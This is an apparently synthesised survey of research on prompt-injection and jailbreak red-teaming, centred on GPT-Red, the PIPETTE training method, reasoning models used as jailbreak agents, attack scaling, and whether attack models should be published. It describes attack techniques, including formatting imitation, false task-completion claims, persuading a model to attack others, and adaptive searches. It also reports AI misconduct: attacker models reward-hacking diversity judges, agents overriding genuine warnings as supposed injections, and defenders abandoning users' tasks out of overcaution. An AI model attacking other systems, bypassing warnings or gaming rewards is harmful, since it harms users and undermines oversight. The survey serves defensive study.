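OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), describes using GPT-Red again to test these two later models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The attack success rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, down from 0.05% and 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

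The smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, did not show the same progress. It resisted 99.79% of direct and 95.80% of indirect injections, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the system card. Indirect attacks succeeded 4.20% of the time, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A change in GPT-Red or in the test scenarios could explain a difference of this size, so it isn't firm evidence that the newer model is weaker. The result does suggest that resistance to indirect injection is improving slowly, if at all, after the large gains between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6.

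Both GPT-6 models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on jailbreaks over several turns, however many attempts the attacker had.

The report also describes a possible side effect of teaching models to distrust what they read. In tests of whether the GPT-6 models obey system warnings, they sometimes mistook an obstacle that was part of the test for a prompt injection. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Sol got around the restrictions in 28% of cases, down from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The report doesn't link these mistakes to training on GPT-Red's attacks, and the models' growing ability to recognise tests may also play a part. But an agent that dismisses a genuine warning as an attack can do harm even when nobody is attacking it, and measuring how often it resists injections would not reveal the problem.

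## PIPETTE: why more successful attacks can train a weaker defence

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had found. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where an attacker that succeeded more often did not supply better data for this kind of training. They compared defenders trained on attacks from PISmith and RL-Hammer, then built a method that rewards an attacker for finding new techniques.

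### The experiment with two collections of attacks

He and colleagues ran both attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from AgentDyn and kept every successful attack. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of attacks, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

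They tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo with three attacks that neither had seen. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting a model uses to tell speakers apart. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, use a language model to rewrite the injection up to about 250 times per case. Each copy's score is its worst result across the three attacks. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 19 of the 40 cases, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

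The team repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four setups, but the gap was only one or two cases in each new setup. On Llama, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks did worse by one case after reinforcement learning (11 compared with 10) and by two after fine-tuning (8 compared with 6). On Qwen with fine-tuning, it did better by one (5 compared with 6). The Llama results are also weak evidence on whether more successful attacks help, because the two attackers had broken almost the same share of tasks on that model, 27.32% and 25.18%.

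The finding therefore rests mostly on 19 cases compared with 11. If the two copies were equally robust and the results were independent samples, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. It is safer to conclude that PISmith's 2,850 extra attacks did not reliably help than that they did harm.

The team also selected the 40 cases rather than sampling them at random. Because each attempt requires a full run of the agent, they chose cases in which simple attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, ten from each of AgentDojo's four domains. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots, not the whole benchmark. The cases suited Llama less well, since the two searches broke the undefended Llama in only three and seven of them. At their worst, the Llama copies trained by reinforcement learning did no better than the undefended Llama did against those searches. However,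 their worst results may have come from ChatInject, and the paper doesn't report how the undefended Llama did against ChatInject on these cases.

### New wording for the same technique

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith applied a few techniques to more tasks. One technique is to claim that the user's task is already finished. A defender trained on thousands of versions of that claim may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to other techniques.

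He, Wang and colleagues had seen a sign of this in June 2026 while developing RETA, the defence described in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and attacks from RL-Hammer, whose output had clustered on two templates. The average success rate across five unfamiliar kinds of attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

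Attackers become less varied even when the defender is learning too. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. After 12 rounds, the attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, measured by embedding distance, while their success rates rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

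PISmith's entropy bonus and RL-Hammer's diversity rewards encourage variety in the text of attacks, but RL-Hammer's attacker learned to earn its rewards with superficial changes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded differences in wording, the similarity of wording between attacks fell from 0.56 to 0.02, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the similarity of their embeddings rose from 0.65 to 0.72, so by that measure the attacks became more alike.

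Using a language model to judge variety did not solve the problem. The judge's similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.00, but embedding similarity barely changed. This reward hacking hardly affected the attacker's success rate, which stayed at or above 97% in every version.

Earlier work had also noticed how hard diversity is to measure, which is why Beutel and colleagues printed sample attacks alongside their scores. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that distance between embeddings doesn't necessarily mean different attack styles or kinds of harm, and bases its reward on those categories instead.

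An attacker's success rate also doesn't show whether the attacker is missing a technique. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison in which a search that refined what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81. It also cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

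*AutoPI* itself involves no training. A language model writes an injection for each of 132 entries in a published list of techniques, then reworks the ones that fail. Against one Qwen model, it found a working attack for over 90% of the broader techniques on the list, while no competing attacker exceeded 65%. A fixed list makes attackers easy to compare, but it can't include techniques that nobody has described yet.

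### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE builds its list from the attacks themselves, using a method from Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026). In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, they argue that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. They extracted 16,901 technique descriptions from 32 papers and compressed them into about 397 components. According to the paper's project page, five to seven of these were enough, on average, to reconstruct a technique from a later attack.

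PIPETTE's attacker starts from the same model as the defender. After a cold start on simple attacks, it writes out its reasoning and then an injection, which the training program tries on the untrained defender. If the injection works, the method processes it as follows:

1. A small language model describes how the injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
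2. An embedding model turns the description into a vector.
3. The program looks for a few known components that add up to roughly that vector.
4. A larger language model reads the attack and the descriptions of those components, then rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it.
5. The program rescales the rating to an explainability score, $\text{ES}$, from 0 to 1.

The attacker then earns a coverage reward:

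$$r_{\text{cov}} = \begin{cases} 1-\text{ES} & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

RETA had used a similar reward without the condition, so a failed attack could earn it just by being strange.

The components come from dictionary learning. With the description vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$, the program looks for a matrix of components $D$ and a matrix of weights $\Gamma$ that solve

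$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

The first term is small when the components reproduce the descriptions well. The second is small when most weights are zero, so each description has to combine only a few components.

Suppose the known components are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The attack (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6 of the first component plus 0.8 of the second. The attack (0.6, 0, 0.8) also contains 0.6 of the first, but no combination of the two components can produce the remaining 0.8, because both are zero in the third coordinate. If the grader rates the first attack 5 and the second attack 2, their explainability scores are 1 and 0.25, and their coverage rewards are 0 and 0.75.

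Like AdvGRPO, PIPETTE standardises each reward separately before combining them. Suppose a group contains five attacks of the familiar kind and one of the new kind, and all six succeed. The success reward gives every attack an advantage of zero, while the coverage reward gives the new attack 2.24 and the others −0.45. Training therefore moves the attacker away from a technique that still works.

If all six attacks used the same technique but the grader mistakenly rated one of them 4 instead of 5, that attack would get the same advantage of 2.24.

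Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the components. It adds only successful attacks with an explainability score below 0.5, which prevents copies of a common technique from dominating. It also keeps earlier entries, so the attacker gains little by returning to an old technique.

He and colleagues used the same score to check whether the older attackers had stopped finding new techniques. They built components from each attacker's successes and measured how well these explained ChatInject, which none of the attackers had trained on. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted downward.

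A growing collection can't lose techniques, so a falling score must partly reflect how often each technique appears. He et al. suggest that repeated attacks may have dominated the components. They have not checked the grader against human ratings, which matters because RL-Hammer's attacker fooled a language model that judged variety.

### Teaching the defender to finish the task

Like GPT-Red's defender, the agent in the first experiment earned a reward only if it resisted the injection and finished the user's task. This outcome reward therefore didn't directly favour abandoning the task whenever something looked suspicious.

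An agent that gives up gets the same score as one that is hijacked, and GRPO applies that score to every token. If an agent does most of the user's task correctly and then follows an injection, training makes the useful steps less likely too. If it ignores a document and happens to finish the task anyway, training reinforces this excessive caution, which will cause failures on tasks that need the document.

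RETA rewarded safety and usefulness separately, so an agent that gave up on the task still earned the safety reward. He et al. found that some of RETA's agents treated all outside data as unsafe and abandoned the user's task. Others wrote that an injected instruction was untrustworthy and then followed it.

PIPETTE trains the defender to reason before each action. The defender has to identify any attempt to redirect it and check that every planned tool call serves the user's goal, and a judge model rewards it for doing both. PIPETTE then adds a reward for individual tokens.

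The agent first acts as it normally would. The training program then runs the same model over the same tokens twice more, each time with an extra note that quotes the injection. One note, $z^+$, says to ignore the injection, and the other, $z^-$, says to follow it. Each token $y_j$ gets the score

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^-, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the token, $H$ is everything the agent has read and done so far, and $y_{<j}$ are the tokens already written in this step. The score is positive if the token is more likely when the model knows to ignore the injection. The notes exist only in training, because a deployed agent has nobody to point out the injection.

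The program subtracts the batch average from the score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the whole run's advantage. Suppose a hijacked run has an advantage of −0.5 and the batch average is zero. A token from the user's task has a probability of 0.6 with the first note and 0.2 with the second, so its advantage rises to −0.39. A token that begins the attacker's tool call has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, so its advantage falls to −0.70. Training still makes both tokens less likely, but it discourages the harmful one more.

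The next table shows what each part added for Qwen3-4B when the training attacks stayed the same. The second column gives the success rate of ChatInject, and the third gives the share of user tasks finished during those attacks.

| Defence training | Attack success | Tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Outcome reward | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
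| Outcome reward and reasoning | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| Outcome reward, reasoning and token reward | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The outcome reward accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success. Reasoning mainly helped the agent keep working during an attack. The token reward had its largest effect on clean tasks, but there were only 97 of these, so the rise from 61.86% to 64.95% is a difference of three tasks, from 60 to 63. This is weak evidence that the training improved the agent, though it is good evidence that the training did little harm.

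The benefit is clearer on Llama. The undefended model finished 39 clean tasks. After training on PIPETTE's attacks, it finished 29 with fine-tuning, 34 with the outcome reward and 40 with the full method.

### Changing only the attacks

To test the attacks separately, He and colleagues used PIPETTE's collection in the four setups from the first experiment, with ordinary defence training. Each cell gives the worst number of hijacked cases out of 40, then the number of clean tasks finished out of 97.

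| Defence training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, outcome reward | 11 / 53 | 19 / 59 | 8 / 58 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 / 48 | 5 / 52 | 1 / 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, outcome reward | 10 / 29 | 11 / 25 | 4 / 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 / 15 | 8 / 16 | 2 / 29 |

Training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust defender every time, while the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer was less consistent. It also harmed Llama's performance on ordinary tasks much less. Fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks was enough to make both models hard to hijack, so its own defence training may mainly help by preserving usefulness.

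But these results do not isolate the effect of the coverage reward. PIPETTE's attacker drew 12 tasks per training step, while the other two drew four. Over 250 steps, it made 3,000 draws and they each made 1,000, all from the same 560 tasks, so some of the variety may come from training on more tasks. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen) and used PISmith's entropy bonus. The paper does not test the attacker without the coverage reward, or without its written reasoning.

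RETA provides a more direct test, in which He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer's training with and without the earlier form of the reward and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step stage. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% at the first stage to 25% at the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trend favours the reward, but the last defender from the run with it was no more robust than the first defender from the run without it.

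### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Fixed attacks almost never succeeded against defenders trained with the full method. Across five kinds of attack on AgentDojo, the average success rate was 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and 0.43% on Llama. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has different tasks, it was 0.70% and 0.50%. AgentDojo is not entirely new to these defenders, because AgentDyn extends it and some tools and attack goals are similar.

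A few other defences stopped more of the ChatInject attacks than PIPETTE did but interfered with the agent's work. On Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard, which discards text it flags, let through 0.24% of the attacks, but the agent finished 16.19% of the user tasks, compared with 58.10% with PIPETTE.

Fixed attacks hardly distinguish PIPETTE from other defences that retrain the model, most of which also score below 1%. The two searches separate them better. These are results on the same 40 cases, with up to about 250 attempts at each:

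| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the genetic search's successes fell from 37 to four, a drop far too large to be chance. Under the same search, PIPETTE and Meta-SecAlign differed by only four cases. PIPETTE reduced the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B finished during the searches from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%. Without attacks, the model finished 90 of the 97 tasks after PIPETTE training, compared with 91 before training and 82 with SecOPD.

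The searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections and received no information about how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker could do much better. With only ten attempts, the attacker trained in *Climbing the Hill* beat a Qwen model with SecOPD far more often than the genetic search did here, although the benchmark was different. Nobody has reported testing PIPETTE against an attacker trained that way.

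PIPETTE also attacks only the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that the defence training introduces. The PIPETTE paper leaves further rounds to future work and notes that a new attacker might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn anything. Intermediate targets, as in *Climbing the Hill*, or a mixed population of defenders, as in GPT-Red, could help the new attacker get started.

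Developers can act on the main lesson without adopting PIPETTE. Zorz (2026) suggests in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor reports testing an agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers should wonder how many were really the same attack.

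## Who benefits when attack models are trained and published

A developer can use an attack model like PIPETTE's to harden an agent, and a criminal could use the same model to hijack one. The reward used to train such a model doesn't depend on who trains it. In Reason2Attack, for example, a prompt that gets past the filter earns 0.8 points.

A developer needs an attack model to find as many weaknesses as possible, while a criminal needs only one working attack. Mode collapse, where the model keeps producing similar prompts, therefore makes it much less useful for defence but hardly matters for crime. A criminal could reuse the sentences that RL-Hammer's attack model kept repeating.

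Developers do have the advantage of seeing more of their own systems than outsiders can, and they can close an attacker's accounts.

### What the teams released

Guo and colleagues link to public code for Jailbreak-R1, and other researchers have since run the trained model. The paper prints several successful attacks in full, along with the targets' replies. It opens with a warning about offensive content but does not discuss misuse or mention contacting the companies whose models they broke, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Guo and colleagues note that safety classifiers easily detect the attacks. This reduces the danger for services that run such classifiers, but many people run open models without one.

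OpenAI published a paper on how it trained GPT-Red but did not release the model. Its announcement of *GPT-Red* explains that keeping the attacker separate from deployed models keeps its malicious abilities from adversaries, while the deployed models still become more robust. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous to give anyone else access. The announcement doesn't put it that strongly, and even includes one injection that worked on GPT-5.1, next to GPT-5.6's refusal to follow it.

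OpenAI also disclosed the flaws GPT-Red found in the vending machine agent. New safeguards were still in testing when OpenAI announced the model. It made the self-copying injections public 90 days after finding them, which is a common deadline for disclosing software flaws.

Self-play can make it impossible to publish the defender without the attacker. Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, so anyone who downloads its published defender also has its attacker. GPT-Red and AdvGame train separate models, so a team can release one without the other.

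In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) published their design and results but withheld the attackers' instructions, the test requests and the conversations, which they share with researchers on request. They argue that warning developers and policymakers does more good than staying silent, but that the full materials could be misused.

### Reasoning models that attack without attack training

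Whether to release a trained attack model depends partly on what people can already do without one. Hagendorff and colleagues tested four ordinary reasoning models as attackers. Each held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

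The table shows the share of requests for which an attacker got at least one top-scoring reply from any target. The last row is a control that used a non-reasoning model and only ten of the requests.

| Attacker | Requests with a top-scoring reply | Average score per reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |
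| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | not given | 0.89 |

The abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring reply at least once. But each request was tried in 36 conversations, which produced 360 replies, and only 2.3% to 7.9% of replies received the top score, depending on the type of request. Success also varied widely by target model. The four attackers together got top-scoring replies from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, from GPT-4o on 61%, and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 3% (two requests).

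The control, DeepSeek-V3, offers some evidence that reasoning helps an attacker. DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same base model but reasons, scored about twice as high on average. Only four of the 900 replies to DeepSeek-V3 received the top score. However, Hagendorff and colleagues had refined the instructions in extensive trials of the reasoning attackers and then reused them for the control. Qwen3 235B also reasons, but it did worse than the control because it often revealed its tactics to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker.

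The attackers were also less autonomous than the paper's title suggests. They did not seem able to jailbreak the target when given only a brief order to do so. They needed detailed instructions, and they mostly used the strategies those instructions suggested. The attack depended on these instructions, so Hagendorff and colleagues' decision to withhold them has a practical effect.

In a small test, adding a fixed safety reminder to every message cut the average score of replies to DeepSeek-R1 from 1.84 to 0.86, and only five of 900 replies received the top score. However, the attacker had not been trained against the reminder. In PISmith's prompt injection tests, reminders had almost no effect on a trained attacker.

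Commercial models often refuse to help with attacks, but these refusals are fairly easy to get around. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), an experienced red teamer at Scale AI wrote a conversation that persuaded Claude Sonnet 3.5 to attack other models. The same conversation, unedited, also persuaded several other companies' models. The persuaded model plans an attack, talks to the target, reads a judge's verdict and tries again with its earlier failures in context. If one strategy keeps failing, it switches to another.

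In tests by Kritz and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the attacker succeeded on 97.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, close to the 98% that Scale AI reports for expert human red teamers. Against the more robust Sonnet 3.5, the best attacker was OpenAI's o3, at 60.5%. Reasoning models improved faster after failed attempts than the other models did. Even without any training, the attackers overrated their own attacks, so the researchers added an outside judge, and then a second judge to check the first one's verdicts.

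Kritz and colleagues released their method and excerpts from the persuading conversation. They argue that red teaming must be automated at scale, with human oversight, as models become more capable.

Attackers can also use extra computation during the attack instead of training a model. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had one model write several prompts, a second explain why some came closer to working than others, and a third revise the plan. They scored each prompt by how likely the target was to begin complying. This gives failed prompts partial credit, much as a process reward does, but the method doesn't change any weights. It helped weak attackers considerably.

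This score requires access to the target's token probabilities. To attack closed models, Sabbaghi and colleagues used prompts developed on other models, and succeeded on 56% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview. Their code is public.

### How success depends on capability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs using four existing jailbreak methods and 50 HarmBench requests. They first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples each to stop them refusing, so that refusals to attack would not distort the results. Each attack had up to 25 attempts.

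They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. For any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, their median fit is

$$\text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,[\,\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t)\,] - 0.79$$

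where $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When an attacker and a target both score 50%, the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 50%, the prediction is 83%. With the scores the other way round, it is 4%.

A deployed system becomes less safe as attackers improve, even if the system itself doesn't change. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting such systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. They also expect human red teamers to become less effective as the models they test become more capable than they are.

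Hagendorff and colleagues call a similar danger "alignment regression", in which each generation of models gets better at breaking other models' safeguards. The scaling results support this for older targets, but they don't show that newer targets will get easier to break, because greater capability also made targets harder to jailbreak.

A model's capability doesn't fully predict how well it resists attacks. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, possibly because of heavier safety training, although Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. The exam is also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. This may mean that persuasion matters, but the study can't establish that.

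### What training adds

Off-the-shelf models already do well at attacking weakly defended chatbots. Attack training matters more when these models rarely succeed, as on Slingshot's very hard tasks or the harder coding-agent tasks in GPT-Red's test.

Training can also let a small model successfully attack much more capable ones, which the scaling curve predicts should be rare. Panfilov and colleagues anticipated this possibility but argued that attackers trained on a particular target often transfer poorly to newer ones. *Climbing the Hill* weakens that argument, since its small attacker also worked on recent models it had never trained against. The comparison is loose, because the scaling study measured jailbreaks and this attacker writes prompt injections.

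The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated with recent work) reports the same pattern for jailbreaks. It describes attackers with only one billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models.

A trained attacker is also cheap to run. Guo and colleagues report that attacking with Jailbreak-R1 costs 34% as much as other methods, mainly because it needs only a 7-billion-parameter model and a short instruction. Training it took a server cluster with eight data-centre GPUs and several models working together. Anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids that expense, so publishing the weights helps them more than a description of the method would.

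### The case for publishing

Researchers can check each other's claims only if they can run each other's attacks. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open benchmark, provides standard code for attacks and defences because small choices, such as how to sample the target's replies, can greatly change the results.

Several findings about trained attackers depended on this kind of access. Because Jailbreak-R1's model was public, Kwon and colleagues could check the claim that its attacks are varied. He and colleagues needed both PISmith and RL-Hammer to compare them as sources of training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can run such tests on GPT-Red, so readers have only the company's own account of its results.

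Published attack models also help developers who can't afford to train their own. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT, who worked on an earlier reinforcement learning method for red teaming, recommends that method to anyone who is releasing a model and is unsure how it will behave. He argues in MIT's *A faster, better way* that manual checking cannot keep up. OpenAI made a similar contribution in 2024 by publishing a method from Beutel and colleagues.

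Small developers could instead use off-the-shelf models as attackers, which would catch the easy failures. But a system that withstands these models may still fall to one trained to attack, so a developer who runs only the weaker test could think the system is safer than it is.

### The case for holding back

OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red to itself because adversaries could reuse it. ITPro reports that the company has acknowledged that security tools in general help attackers as well as defenders, and that it relies on several layers of access control and monitoring to limit attackers' use of them.

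Attacks developed on one system often work on others, as Reason2Attack's prompts did on commercial image models. Publishing an attack model trained against an old research model can therefore put current commercial services at risk.

Fixing a weakness in a model is slow. A software company can often patch a single flaw, but teaching a model to resist a new kind of attack usually means training it further and checking that it still works. OpenAI needed several model generations to make its models resist most attacks that imitate the models' own reasoning. The developer of an open model can release a safer version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

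Keeping GPT-Red private did not, however, prevent others from finding ways to break GPT-5.6, which it had helped to protect. Only two months after OpenAI announced GPT-Red, *Climbing the Hill* showed that a small attacker could learn to beat GPT-5.6 through ordinary access to commercial models. Still, GPT-Red's creators doubt that anyone could easily build its equal, and no academic team has matched the range of tasks it trained on.

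Giving vetted people access is a compromise that already works for human red teaming. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests on models with their safeguards in place. It also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements. Kahn describes both in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October contest on indirect prompt injection. OpenAI likewise gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to its ChatGPT Agent so government experts could look for vulnerabilities.

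The case for withholding an attack model's weights is strongest when the model was trained against systems in current use and their developers have not had time to respond. The case is weak when the model mainly beats chatbots from 2023, which anyone can jailbreak with an ordinary reasoning model and some well-written instructions. The case for withholding code is between these two in strength, because others can use the code to check a result but also to train a new attacker against a current system.

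### Evidence of misuse

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal using a language model trained to write adversarial prompts. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists GPT-Red as a hazard, not an incident, because the entry's sources report no actual harm. The entry, *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing*, is machine-written and does not represent the OECD's official view. It also covers only GPT-Red, the attack model that outsiders are least able to misuse.

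Panfilov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that jailbroken models of any kind had caused limited real-world harm, if any. They cited a robot dog that researchers jailbroke as a demonstration as an example of what could go wrong.

The general rise in AI-assisted hacking is not evidence that anyone is using trained prompt-writers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had become faster and cheaper but were not novel. In those attacks, people use AI to break into computer systems, whereas an adversarial prompt targets an AI system. The two can overlap when a hacker hijacks a company's AI agent to get at the company's files.

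The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. A victim who finds a malicious instruction in an email can't usually tell whether a person, an ordinary chatbot or a trained attacker wrote it. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in private has no reason to report it. Criminals may also have had little need for trained attackers, since simpler methods still work on many systems. That could change as those methods stop working.

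### Legal duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. It lists red teaming among the methods for evaluating models and calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Companies that sign it must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

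Neither text requires a provider to train an attacker. Human testers or an off-the-shelf model could be enough for now, but what counts as state of the art will change. If trained attackers keep finding weaknesses that other methods miss, large providers will find it harder to justify testing without one.

These duties concern systemic risks, so many prompt injections may fall outside them. The code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An injection that makes an agent leak one person's emails does not clearly fit any of them.

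The AI Act has no rule specifically about releasing attack models. Its list of banned practices doesn't include them, and it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can legally become its provider, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Jailbreak-R1's reinforcement learning involved about 36,000 short outputs, a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens used to train its base model.

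A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed mainly for such attacks, but only if they intend the programs to be used to commit an offence. Researchers who publish an attack model to help defenders don't have that intent. It is also unclear which attacks on language models the directive covers. A prompt injection that makes an agent hand over private files resembles the unauthorised access it covers, but persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden question may not involve breaking into anything.
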